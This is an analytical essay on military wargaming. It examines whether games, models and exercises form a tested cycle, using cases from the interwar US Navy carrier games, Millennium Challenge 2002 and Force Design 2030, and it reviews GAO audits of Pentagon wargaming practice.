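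The organisers took some account of the adverse result. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and operational net assessment was not one of them. Bell told Zenko that everyone had learned from the defeat, and estimated that he later set up at least 20 teams to challenge plans from an enemy's point of view.

Other officers would have had trouble learning from it. Myers's article says that most participants judged the event a success, and it never mentions the loss of the fleet. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports that the 752-page final report called the loss "moderately unsuccessful". The final report was not published for at least eight years. Jones requested Van Riper's account in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, which says the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

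### A game's finding that the experiment supported

One finding from the original tabletop game fared better. According to Cash, the game had shown that a headquarters assembled from scratch in a crisis took too long to become effective. The command therefore created a permanent group of 55 specialists who could join whichever headquarters was to lead an operation.

Millennium Challenge tested this idea partly by accident. The headquarters that had prepared for 18 months left for Afghanistan in June 2002, and its replacement, III Corps, had less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said that with the specialists' help, III Corps did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. The test was fairly demanding because the change of headquarters was unplanned and happened before the controllers began to script the fighting.

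It was still only one trial, with no second headquarters working without the specialists for comparison. The command had also given every participant the same communications equipment and software, which Kernan called a tremendous help. To separate the specialists' effect from that of the equipment, two similar headquarters could prepare for the same operation at equally short notice, both with the new equipment but only one with the specialists.

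## Cases in which the cycle was run

The best-known example of the cycle is the US Navy between the world wars. Perla and colleagues say that technical research, fleet exercises and games at the Naval War College were essential in preparing the Navy's leaders for the Second World War. In *Winning a Future War*, a Navy-sponsored history, Friedman (2017) argues that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a battleship fleet into one that could fight its way across the Pacific.

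### Games, Fleet Problems and bureaus

The college, in Newport, Rhode Island, built its courses around games from 1919 to 1941. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman explains that students finished every year with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the Navy's plan for fighting Japan. That makes about twenty Big Games, and students also played shorter tactical games every year. The fleet held 21 "Fleet Problems", large exercises at sea, between 1923 and 1940. Nofi (2010) examines each of them in *To Train the Fleet for War*.

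Games and Fleet Problems made up for some of each other's limits. Fleet Problems were short, and commanders could not try dangerous night attacks. The Japanese also listened to the radio traffic and sometimes worked out parts of the American war plans. A game could cover a whole campaign in private, but it depended on rules that someone had written.

The college drew those rules partly from reports of what had happened at sea, and revised them constantly. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in its War Gaming Department, notes in another essay for the Hoover Institution that members of the college's staff also umpired the Fleet Problems. The Navy's technical bureaus commented on the rules and calculated which ships could be built. Until 1934 the college belonged to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, so its findings could easily reach the people who wrote war plans.

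### Landing aircraft faster

In early 1924, when the Navy's only carrier was the small, experimental *Langley*, students wargamed the defence of a convoy sailing from Guam to the Philippines, with Blue as the United States and Orange as Japan. Under the rules, a carrier could land one aircraft every two minutes. At one point Blue had 41 fighters in the air, many of them low on fuel. Landing them all would have taken 82 minutes, and 17 had to come down in the sea.

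In a game the following year, two large American carriers faced six smaller British ones with about the same number of aircraft in total. The British wrecked both American flight decks, while the Americans wrecked only four of the six British ones. Repeated games suggested that a carrier had to get as much as possible out of its first strike, because it might never launch a second.

Captain Joseph Reeves almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the 1924 game, and then headed the college's tactics department. In September 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, most of which were on the *Langley*. The ship carried eight, and he told the pilots that it would soon carry 14, and later more, so they would have to take off and land much faster.

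In December 1925 the crew needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten aircraft, a time then considered excellent. At three and a half minutes per aircraft, this was slower than the two-minute rule in the games, which had been optimistic. Landings took this long because the crew lowered each aircraft into the hangar before the next one landed. Reeves had them push each aircraft forward along the deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land. By August 1926 the interval was down to 90 seconds, and Reeves expected to operate 28 aircraft.

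These trials could have shown that the idea was wrong. The pilots thought the method too dangerous, and Friedman says they were partly right. If aircraft had kept crashing into the barrier, the Navy would have learned that a carrier could not safely land them at a much faster rate.

The results then went back into the games. The 1929 rules no longer required an empty deck before an aircraft could land, and they let a torpedo bomber take off every 15 seconds instead of every two minutes. The 1933 rules cut the landing interval to 30 seconds. If aircraft can stay up for two hours, a carrier that lands one every two minutes can operate at most 60. With a 30-second interval, the limit is 240, so deck space becomes the constraint. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

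The evidence for the beginning of this story is much weaker than the evidence for the rest. Friedman acknowledges that no record survives of what Reeves thought of either game, and Reeves's thesis at the college was about battleship gunnery. He had eight aircraft, and two very large carriers were about to join the fleet, so he might have wanted faster landings anyway. Still, the game probably helped to raise the question.

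### Choosing the next carriers

In the design of new carriers, an exercise corrected a decision that had been based largely on games. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited total carrier tonnage. After *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, its two large carriers, the United States had 69,000 tons left, enough for three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800.

In 1927 the college's president, William Pratt, used the results of its games to advise the Navy. He mainly argued that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need enough aircraft to beat Japan's carriers and its land-based aircraft combined. Forrest Sherman, a lieutenant at the college, had worked out how to handle the fleet's aircraft on deck by moving cardboard aircraft around model decks. Pratt hoped to add many 10,000-ton carriers, which the treaty did not limit, but the Bureau of Construction and Repair judged them unworkable. The bureau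 estimated that five 13,800-ton ships would hold about 6 percent more aircraft than three large ones. The General Board, which set the requirements for new ships, switched to the 13,800-ton design that September.

The first ship of this kind was the *Ranger*. To fit in more aircraft, its designers left out armour and accepted a speed of 29.6 knots, compared with 33 for the two large carriers. Then, in Fleet Problem IX, the *Saratoga*, sailing almost alone, made a successful surprise attack on the Panama Canal, although the defenders had more fighters. This single exercise suggested that the *Ranger*'s designers had been wrong to sacrifice speed and armour for more aircraft.

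Some officers wanted the next carrier to stay with the battleships. In 1931 Harris Laning, by then president of the college, argued against this, citing both games and experience at sea. He said carriers would often have to operate alone and therefore needed speed and protection. The General Board agreed, and the Navy built the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*. The *Essex* class, the Navy's standard fleet carrier in the Second World War, was essentially an enlarged *Yorktown*. The exercise changed which of the earlier games' findings took priority but did not refute the games, which had already shown that carriers needed speed.

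The Navy also dropped an idea that had done well in games. Flight-deck cruisers, which were half cruiser and half carrier, proved extremely useful scouts in the games of 1931, although the college admitted it could not judge whether such a ship was feasible. In 1934 Reeves, by then commander of the fleet, objected that a 200-foot flight deck would restrict flying intolerably and be very dangerous. Aircraft were already crashing into the barriers on carriers with much longer decks. The General Board considered testing the idea on a modified carrier but lost interest as new carriers neared completion, and the Navy never built a flight-deck cruiser.

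### Crossing the Pacific

The most influential single game, the Big Game of 1933, had no such trial to support it. For years the Navy had planned to send the fleet straight to the Philippines, a strategy officers called the "through ticket to Manila". The game ended in disaster for Blue, the American side. Friedman's essay for the Hoover Institution says that the evaluator's comments led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan so that the fleet would advance step by step, seizing islands as bases on the way. In a sequel in 1934, Blue could not both hold its temporary base in the Philippines and protect its supply convoy.

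Both games depended on the same kind of rules, and no exercise could show whether Japanese aircraft and submarines would wear down a fleet over thousands of miles, so the new plan's strategy went untested before the war. The plan also raised the question of whether troops could land on defended islands, and the Navy tested the techniques for this in a series of Fleet Landing Exercises before the war.

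### What peacetime trials could not measure

In 1935 Ernest King, then chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, remarked that the game rules for aircraft rested on opinion as much as experience. According to Friedman, he said this because aircraft were the only naval weapon that had not yet had a real test in war.

The remark applies to some rules much more than others. An observer with a stopwatch could measure how fast the *Langley* landed its aircraft. The Navy also bombed real warships as an experiment, and the college lowered its estimate of the chance of hitting a manoeuvring ship. But no peacetime trial could show how many bombers a fighter patrol or the ships' guns would shoot down. Laning had named these as the two great unanswered questions about aircraft, and they remained unanswered until the war. A cycle run entirely in peacetime can correct the figures for movement and handling but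 leave those for combat close to guesses.

The games also never included a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, perhaps because players expected powerful neutral countries to limit how either side fought. The college did not foresee how fast construction battalions could build airfields on captured islands. In some games Blue used gas to keep bypassed Japanese airfields out of action, but American leaders never permitted the use of gas in the war.

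The games predicted some Japanese tactics well. Players on the Orange side, which represented Japan, often chose risky night torpedo attacks. Observers later attributed Japan's use of such attacks to national character, but the players had chosen them because their side was weaker and needed to reduce the American fleet before a decisive battle.

### The Strategic Studies Group

Later cases are much harder to check. In the 1980s the Strategic Studies Group, which worked for the Chief of Naval Operations, ran games and analyses on how patrol aircraft, ships and submarines could work together against Soviet submarines. Pournelle reports that captains from the group then took leading positions in the fleet and put the tactics into practice.

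This is a good way to carry an idea from a game to the fleet, because the people who understand it best go with it. But using a tactic does not by itself test it. Pournelle gives no success rates for the old and new tactics, and no example of a tactic that failed at sea and went back for revision. Officers who helped to invent a method may also be slow to notice its faults. Pournelle says the captains made it clear to the Russians that Russia would be no match for the Americans in a war. An exercise could not have settled that claim about deterrence either.

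### Halsey Alfa

Halsey Alfa is a research group at the Naval War College that combines repeated games with detailed technical analysis. Perla and colleagues say that its work has influenced fleet experiments and exercises and informed decisions about future equipment and operations. An officer who recommends the programme, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), says that Halsey Alfa and its sister group Halsey Bravo, which studies conflict with Iran, have together run more than one hundred games since 2003. The programme runs three ten-week games a year, and admirals and the Navy's headquarters staff regularly read the results.

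Halsey Alfa has lasted, which gives it a great advantage over most wargaming. A group that games similar problems year after year can put an exercise result into its rules a few months later. But neither account names an exercise that contradicted one of the group's games, or equipment that the Navy bought or cancelled as a result. Halsey Alfa's readers in the Navy may know of dozens of such examples, but nobody outside the Navy can count them.

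### Force Design 2030

General Berger's reorganisation of the Marine Corps began in 2019 and drew on the example of the interwar games. The Marines held twenty major games in the first two years, as well as several smaller ones. According to Ambler and colleagues, the Marines used a series of games and workshops to examine whether existing concepts would work against an adversary in the Indo-Pacific, and concluded that they needed a new one. The new concept, called the Stand-in Force, relies on small units that stay within reach of the enemy's weapons.

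Ambler and colleagues support this use of games but do not describe an exercise that the concept could have failed. They say that the Marine Corps never codified a process for deciding the order of its games, so they propose their own sequence of five.

The plan became controversial because the Marines gave up all their tanks and much of their cannon artillery to pay for new equipment. From 2022 a group of retired generals, including Paul Van Riper, campaigned against it. They argued that the service had given up proven weapons before showing that the replacements would work. Ambler and colleagues partly defend moving early. They say that designing a force takes years, and that a service may adopt parts of the design sooner if the evidence suggests at first sight that those parts are valuable.

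The disagreement is largely about how much testing should come before a decision that is hard to reverse. A service can try a new missile unit while it keeps its tanks, and stop if the unit does badly. If it has already disbanded its tank battalions, finding problems with the new concept in an exercise is too late to be of much use. Most of the games are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any compared the new force with the old one on equal terms.

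### The four tests applied

The table applies this reference's four tests to each case. The interwar Navy has three rows because its questions fared differently.

| Case | Traced to a particular game? | Could a test have gone against it? | Is there a record? | Did the result change something later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster landings, 1924–1933 | Probably, through Reeves | Yes, trials on the *Langley* | Yes | Yes, the game rules and the number of aircraft on a carrier |
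| Carrier design, 1925–1931 | Yes, to games that Pratt cited | Yes, Fleet Problem IX | Yes | Yes, the *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* |
| Route across the Pacific, 1933 | Yes, the Big Game | Only for the landings | Yes | The plan changed before any test |
| Strategic Studies Group | To a series, not to one game | Unknown | None open to outsiders | Fleet tactics changed, but not demonstrably because of a test |
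| Halsey Alfa | Unknown | Unknown | Internal | Advocates say so, without examples |
| Force Design 2030 | To a series, not to one game | Not shown publicly | Mostly internal | The force changed, but not demonstrably because of a test |

Only carrier design clearly passes all four. Faster landings pass if one accepts that Reeves learned from the games. The three later cases may well include full cycles, but the public evidence does not establish that any of them does. Historians gained access to the interwar archives decades later, so some of the difference between the rows is due to secrecy.

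### Did the cycle cause the success?

An organisation that passes the tests has completed a cycle, but the cycle may not have led to better decisions. Claims that it did often appear without evidence. For example, GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by the congressional audit office, mentions that people considered the Navy's prewar games instrumental to its victory in the Pacific. The report is about how the Pentagon manages wargames today and does not examine that claim.

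Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told students at Newport in 1960 that they had played the war so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". An essay for the Hoover Institution calls this quotation part of a myth. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* praises the games and the resulting plan, but lists unrestricted submarine warfare, carrier task forces and the atomic bomb among the major departures from that plan. The carrier task forces are hard to reconcile with the view that the games produced the carrier fleet, because carriers in the games had survived best by operating singly.

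Historians also disagree about how the games had their effect. Friedman treats the college as the Navy's laboratory and traces particular ships and plans to its results. The essay on the myth says that the Navy's leaders often overlooked or dismissed the games, and that their main influence was on a generation of students. Logel, in the essay for the Hoover Institution, complains that descriptions of the games change to suit whoever is promoting wargaming, and argues that the games succeeded by teaching habits of mind, not by prediction. If Logel is right, the games could have helped to win the war even if nobody had tested their findings at sea, and the Navy's victory would be weak evidence that the cycle works.

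The evidence for an effect through education is limited. Kennedy (1975), in *United States Naval War College, 1919–1941*, says that graduates served throughout the Navy's command structure, and Friedman reports that all but one of the admirals commanding combat formations in 1941 had attended the college. Because nearly all of them had the same training, there is no comparable group without it, and graduates commanded in the Navy's defeats as well as its victories.

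A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute credits the fleet, not the college, with developing the strategy and tactics of the air war. The same writer is mystified that, after so many Fleet Problems, the Navy was unprepared for Pearl Harbor and managed the Battle of Midway badly. The example of the *Langley* suggests that the argument over credit may be misplaced, since Reeves had served at the college and in the fleet.

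#### Treaties, money and the fall of France

Several other causes had little to do with games. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were so large because the Washington treaty let the Navy convert two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. Friedman says that without them, the potential of naval aviation would have been far more theoretical.

The games had helped to determine what the new carriers looked like, but by the end they had little effect on how many there were. The college's influence fell after 1934, when the Navy moved it into the school system, and the building programmes for 1939 and 1940 contained no carriers. Planners then proposed four carriers as part of a 25 percent increase in the fleet. After France fell in 1940, Congress approved an increase of 70 percent, and the plan grew to 11 carriers. Friedman thinks somebody simply scaled up the first figure, because 4 × 70/25 is 11.2.

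Luck mattered too. StrategyPage's *Wargaming and the Pacific War*, a review of Friedman's book, says that the course of the war depended very narrowly on the carrier battles of 1942. If the Navy had lost at Midway, historians might now be explaining how the same games had misled it.

#### Comparing navies, and comparing questions

Friedman compares this with Britain, whose navy did not use games as a main planning tool. According to the essay for the Hoover Institution, students at the Royal Naval College heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. But Britain's carrier force may also have been weaker because the navy had to compete with the Royal Air Force for money and British aircraft makers had a much smaller naval market.

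Japan is a more difficult comparison because its navy also held games. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says that these became deterministic, meaning that officers used the results as evidence of what would happen. Another CIMSEC article says that bias affected the games before Midway, although games did lead planners to change parts of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This fits the theory that games need an outside check, and shows that holding games was not enough. But the three navies differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate what the cycle contributed.

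Comparing different questions within the American Navy is fairer, because the treaties, budgets and officers were much the same. The Navy studied aircraft handling and carrier design in games, then at sea, then in games again, and its answers held up well in the war. It tested a new magnetic exploder for torpedoes only once, got a misleading result, and went to war with torpedoes that often failed. It never gamed a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, and the decision to wage one was a major departure from the plan.

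This pattern is some of the best evidence for the cycle, but it probably exaggerates the benefit, because the questions that went through a full cycle were also the easier ones to answer. Landing ten aircraft costs little, and the crew can repeat it the next day. Firing live torpedoes at real targets was too expensive for a poor Navy, and nobody can rehearse a war on merchant shipping.

#### Which cases people write about

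Most accounts of the cycle come from people who design wargames, work at the institutions that hold them or want the government to hold more. This affects which cases they describe, even if each account is accurate. Suppose twenty organisations run a full cycle and it makes no difference to their results, with ten succeeding and ten failing. If authors write about eight of the successes and one of the failures, the cycle will appear to have worked in eight cases out of nine.

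The flight-deck cruiser is a useful exception, since historians know of it only because the Navy kept records of its failures. A fair survey would start from a complete list of games and follow every recommendation, including those that led to nothing.

In *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017), John Hanley, who worked with the first 18 Strategic Studies Groups as an analyst and later as deputy director, proposes that analysts compare studies made before an operation with what then happened, and why. The same comparison could show whether the cycle improves decisions. A service could list the questions its games raise, randomly choose half for a full cycle, and decide the rest in the usual way. After some years, it would count how many decisions in each group it had to reverse.

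If a full cycle cut the share of reversals from 50 percent to 20 percent, the service would need about 39 questions in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 20 questions a year, that would take about four years of games. The people who count the reversals should not know which questions went through the cycle, and the service would have to exclude any question too urgent for chance to decide whether it goes through the full cycle.

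## Why defence organisations leave the cycle unfinished

To compare questions that went through a full cycle with those that did not, a service would first need a list of its games. The US Department of Defense does not have a complete one. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a study of Pentagon wargaming by the congressional audit office, GAO, covered more than 50 organisations. Officials uniformly described wargames as part of a cycle of research or a "campaign of learning", and said that nobody should justify a major decision with a single game. Yet the auditors found that some results were not recorded at all and that others were not shared outside the organisation that produced them.

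### What the auditors found

The department has had a central record, the Wargaming Repository, since 2015. Contributing to it is voluntary, except for games that receive money from one central fund. Officials who did not use it said it was hard to navigate, some entries contained nothing they could act on, reports followed no common standard, and too few offices took part for it to be very useful. Several of the services' wargaming officials did not know it existed, and others wrongly believed that nobody maintained it any more.

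Low participation in the Repository perpetuates itself. Each office that doesn't take part makes the Repository less useful to the others, so an office can be right to ignore it even though every office would gain from a complete one. Requiring every office to contribute would solve this problem better than encouraging them to.

Other systems hold more of the data. In 2020 the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, set up the Joint Experimentation Network to keep data on games, experiments and exercises in one place. Staff copied relevant parts of the Repository into it soon afterwards, but have not done so regularly since. The Army used a system called Forge, the agency that runs spy satellites had its own, and the Navy was building another. By 2023 the Army and Navy had begun to link their systems to the network but had not finished. To compare every game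 about one adversary, an analyst would have had to search several databases, and would still have missed the games that nobody had entered.

Money and staff were short too. The central Wargaming Incentive Fund had $10 million a year and paid for about half of the requests it received, mostly with awards of $200,000 to $500,000. The Naval War College could meet about 40 percent of the demand for its games. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or in a field such as space, told the auditors that they lacked the resources for the wargaming they needed.

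These estimates come from offices that would benefit from larger budgets, so they may exaggerate the shortage. They also describe a shortage of games, not of tests. If Congress doubled the fund and sponsors spent all the extra money on new games, the share of games with any follow-up would probably fall. The fund could instead reserve half its current budget for tests. It would then pay for only about a quarter of the games sponsors request, but some of those games would lead to evidence from outside the game.

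GAO also observed better practice. In May 2022 the Navy held the second of three games on supplying its forces under attack, with more than 200 participants. The designers used results from the first game and from two related games at CNA, but GAO describes no model or exercise that tested those results.

### The collapse of shared scenarios and the 2015 revival

Pournelle traces the neglect to the end of the Cold War. Leaders' support for the cycle weakened because of budget cuts, including the automatic ones known as sequestration, and uncertainty about who the main enemy was. Individual offices tried to carry on, but without central direction each discipline went back to working alone.

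GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) describes the consequences for planning. In the 1990s each service assessed its needs with its own methods and assumptions, which tended to favour the force it already wanted. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld therefore had no objective basis for choosing between, say, more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force. In 2002 the department introduced Support for Strategic Analysis, a library of shared scenarios, so that the services would start from the same assumptions. For each threat, the Pentagon's policy office wrote a general scenario, the Joint Staff wrote a plan of operations, and the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) estimated in detail which units the plan required.

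The level of detail made the library unworkable. The services wanted enough detail to run their campaign models, and everyone involved had to agree, so a detailed estimate for one scenario took one to two years. CAPE stopped producing these estimates in 2012. By 2014, according to Pournelle, important leaders had disengaged from the process. The Joint Staff stopped writing the plans of operations in 2015 and retired the existing ones in 2018. Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* quotes Chris Dougherty, a former official who had tried to reform the system, as saying he "never saw this process function."

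Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, began reviving wargaming during this collapse. A departmental review in 2015 had found that the results of games did not reach the other services or senior leaders. Work's memoranda that year led to the Repository, the fund, and a group in which wargamers from across the department regularly discuss current and upcoming games.

Colonel Garrett Heath and Oleg Svet, who worked with the Joint Staff office that manages the fund, defended these measures in an article for the Modern War Institute. The Repository then had more than 750 entries. More than 800 officials had viewed them over 14,000 times, and 73 percent of the views came from organisations that had not run the game described. The fund supported 54 games between May 2016 and August 2018, and senior leaders received briefings on 52 of them.

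Work's measures clearly helped results circulate. But views and briefings are not evidence that anyone tested those results, and only about one entry in seven included a full report. Heath and Svet's best example is a game at U.S. Transportation Command, whose commander told Congress in 2018 that the game's lessons had changed how the command planned for losses, cyberattacks and mobilisation. The change can be traced to a particular game, but Heath and Svet mention no test of its lessons before the command changed its plans. If the game's rules exaggerated the losses, the new plans might contain the same error.

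### What changed after the audits

The department's response to the 2019 audit was fairly complete on paper. It created an Analysis Working Group in 2021, and a February 2022 memorandum set standards for studies that support strategic decisions. Analysts who model a joint campaign must include at least one case based on a common starting point and should also include cases that depart from it. GAO closed all three of its recommendations as implemented, but noted that the memorandum does not explicitly require anyone to keep the shared scenarios up to date.

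The department also accepted all ten recommendations of the 2023 audit. GAO still lists seven as open and, as of December 2025, had received no update on any of them.

| Recommendation | Status | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Assess who runs the department's games, and deal with any gaps (two recommendations) | Open | The National Defense University was to carry out the assessment |
| Set a common approach to sharing wargame data | Open | The department paid IDA for a study |
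| Choose an office to keep a common calendar, and require others to report their games to it (two recommendations) | Open | Both steps depend on the IDA study |
| Consider standard training and qualifications: Army | Open | Full implementation depends on extra money |
| The same: Marine Corps | Open | A new wargaming centre is meant to set standards |
| The same: Navy | Closed | The Navy set qualifications in 2023 and now offers a two-week course |
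| The same: Air Force and Space Force (two recommendations) | Closed | Both have set educational requirements |

All three closed recommendations concern training, which a service can largely arrange by itself. The recommendations that require offices to tell one another about their games remain open. Some of that work may have been done, since GAO reports only that the department gave it no update.

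The Pentagon also cut two offices that could have contributed to a cycle. One was the Office of Net Assessment, created in 1973, which sponsored or ran wargames. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes the office's original task as giving the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that the order reassigned all its employees and cancelled related contracts. An encyclopedia article, *Office of Net Assessment*, cites a Washington Post report from October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a reduced form. However, the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), dated June 2026, lists Net Assessment among "former and disestablished positions".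 Both accounts could be correct if the office survives without a director of the old rank.

The second office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic tests of new weapons. These tests can supply measured figures for a game's tables. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth issued a memo limiting the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying some of its work was redundant. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the cut removes more than half of the office and is projected to save $300 million a year.

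GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some outside their expertise. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The services still test their weapons, but an independent expert is now less likely to notice when a result contradicts planners' assumptions.

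Two other recent measures could help. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a 2025 memo from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), requires a council of senior officers to rank the armed forces' main operational problems every year. In each budget cycle, a new board is to choose some of the highest-ranked problems for analysis. Games and tests on those problems would then share a subject and have a way to influence the budget. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) also announced Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it to development and operations through feedback loops. It is too early to credit either measure with completing a cycle.

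### How the links break

Different offices pay for games, models and exercises, and each can do its own job without the others. Suppose a cycle needs a game, a model, a place in an exercise and a second game, and each of the four offices responsible has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

Professional habits make agreement harder. *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense* (Appleget, Kline and Burks, 2020) reports that some senior analysts who began their careers with computer simulations believe wargames have little or no analytic value. Duplicate record-keeping is one sign of such divisions. One directorate of the Joint Staff manages the Repository, and another created the Joint Experimentation Network. The Army is a partial exception, since its analysis centres have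 combined games with simulations for decades.

Many sponsors want only one event. A staff finishing a plan needs to have held a wargame, but testing the game's result would cost more and might mean revising the plan. Joint planning doctrine calls for gaming each possible course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one, so three courses of action require six games. Appleget and colleagues say that commands manage one at best, usually the commander's preferred course of action against the most likely response.

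A report that recommends further study but names no one to do it is often a sign that the event was a one-off. The finding may also be too vague to study. In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*, Compton (2019) complains of million-dollar games whose finding was that cyber will be very important in future wars.

Secrecy limits who can continue the work. The Repository operates at the secret level, so people without access to that network cannot read it, and offices cannot use it for results with a higher classification. Officials told GAO of a research centre that could not properly adjudicate players' moves because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities. Secrecy can also leave a database entry with a title and a contact but no findings. There are good reasons to restrict some reports, such as one on how to sink an American carrier. But secrecy cannot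 be the whole explanation, because some officials who were entitled to use the Repository had never heard of it.

Staff turnover breaks the cycle even when everybody has access. Suppose officers spend three years in a post, and a test takes two years to arrange and report. An officer who sponsors a game at a random point in that posting has a one in three chance of still being there for the result. The chance that both the sponsor and the planner of the exercise will still be there is one in nine. Their successors receive the report but often don't know why the question was asked.

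The wargaming profession is poorly equipped to preserve those reasons. *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) describes a field with no established path from novice to master and a patchwork system for passing on knowledge. Turnover is evident when a new sponsor commissions a game on a question that an earlier game has already raised. Leaders change too. Robert Work left the Pentagon in 2017, and two years later Compton thought that demand for wargaming might be falling.

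Reports also arrive after the decision. Budgets have fixed deadlines, and officials told GAO that outside research centres can take a long time to write up a game. In August 2018, for example, the Pentagon's policy office updated three scenarios, partly to inform the services' budget requests for 2020, but all four services told GAO that they had already finished their analysis for those requests. More broadly, Pournelle writes that the Pentagon's staffs assessed forces only after the budget process had chosen them, when they had little time and no incentive to consider real alternatives.

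Better timing would not help an organisation that would rather not know the result. A service that tests its preferred force may lose funding for that force, and there is no visible penalty for avoiding the test. Officials told GAO in 2019 that the services were reluctant to conduct or share analysis that might weaken the case for their forces. The services had also used their role in writing the shared scenarios to include the ships, aircraft and units they favoured.

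Companies may have a similar motive. One combatant command suspected an aerospace contractor of using a wargame to promote systems it sold.

The sign of an unfinished cycle is an important assumption that nobody varies. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. Even an order from outside may achieve little. Congress made the Navy obtain three alternative designs for its future fleet, each from a different source, but Pournelle saw no significant effect on the Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan.

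More money would help with the staff shortage and perhaps with late reports. It would do much less to stop sponsors from avoiding unwelcome results, because their reasons for doing so would remain.

### The 2019 dispute over who should own the analysis

In October 2019 the website War on the Rocks published three articles in two weeks about who should complete the cycle. Compton, who worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, began the dispute by arguing that outside research centres, contractors and colleges provided a service, in which they gathered experts, divided them into teams and reported what happened. Compton wanted them to take "analytical ownership" by designing the research as a whole, combining games with other methods, and explaining why the results came out as they did. Compton's office had used models to check the assumptions of its games, but according to Compton,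 no outside organisation had shown any interest in doing the same.

Perla and colleagues, all of them at CNA, accepted that there were bad wargames but disagreed about the remedy. They argued that the officials responsible for a problem have to specify what they want to learn, pay for the work and decide what the results mean for them. Contractors can meet such requirements but should not set them. They wrote that CNA had tried to link games with analysis and exercises whenever its sponsors were open to it, and pointed out that Compton's example of good practice was led by government.

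Compton, a Pentagon official, placed the main responsibility on the organisations that the Pentagon hires, and researchers at one of them, CNA, replied that the Pentagon had to lead. GAO's evidence on authority supports CNA. No office oversees wargaming across the department, sponsors may use results as they please, and a research centre cannot order a fleet to test its idea. Appleget and colleagues also believe that only the department can choose to lead a full cycle. They add that by depending on outsiders for its games, the department is in effect outsourcing the thinking behind national defence strategy.

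Compton's complaint is still fair in one respect. A research centre needs no new authority to list a game's testable claims, the inputs they depend on and the results that would count against them. A sponsor may ignore the list, but cannot say that there was nothing to test.

A decision-maker who owns the problem often has the most to lose from the answer, and CNA's reply does not deal with this drawback. Officials told GAO that some internal wargaming teams lack independence and may favour certain results to spare their sponsors embarrassment. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory say they can resist such pressure because their wargamers are not in the sponsor's chain of command. It would therefore make sense for the decision-maker to own the question and the budget, and for a team outside the chain of command to set the test and keep the record.

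Pournelle largely agreed with Compton's criticism, but thought reform also required direction from the secretary of defense and a common set of scenarios. Otherwise an Army game and a Navy model might be based on different wars, and neither could be used to test the other. Perla and colleagues thought common scenarios might have some value, but warned that they might also become another formality, and that designers might "drive a truck through" them to study what they preferred.

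The history of Support for Strategic Analysis suggests that shared scenarios are necessary for comparing the services' proposals but too weak to force a real test unless analysts also have to vary them. In the 1990s the services had no shared scenarios, and nobody could compare their proposals. Once shared scenarios existed, the services still found ways to justify the forces they already planned to have. The 2022 memorandum calls for analysts to vary the scenarios. But GAO closed its recommendations mainly because of memoranda and updated scenarios, so the closure does not show that any service has since produced a study that threatened its own plans.

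Central direction may also be less important than Pournelle suggests. Pournelle reports that the services had voluntarily begun to write joint scenarios and had finished the first joint plan of operations in six months. CAPE's detailed estimates took one to two years, although the two products are not equivalent. So voluntary cooperation can produce a scenario, but it is less likely to produce a test that one of the participants expects to fail.

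### Games that rightly end with the players' learning

Many games do not need a follow-up. Appleget and colleagues point out that an officer in an educational game may learn how to use a new weapon or what it is like to fight an unfamiliar enemy, and that the game usually produces no other result. If the armed forces had to hold an exercise after each classroom game, they would waste a lot of money and probably hold fewer games.

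This is a sound defence of educational games, but it does not answer GAO's criticism, because the 2023 audit did not cover them. Educational games still need accurate rules, because players learn the rules along with the lessons. If the rules give a missile twice its real range, every officer who takes the course may come to rely on the wrong figure. The designers therefore need figures that someone has tested elsewhere, though the course does not need an exercise of its own. The defence also fails if someone later cites the game as evidence for a plan or a purchase. Sponsors could prevent some of this misuse by recording a game's purpose before play begins.

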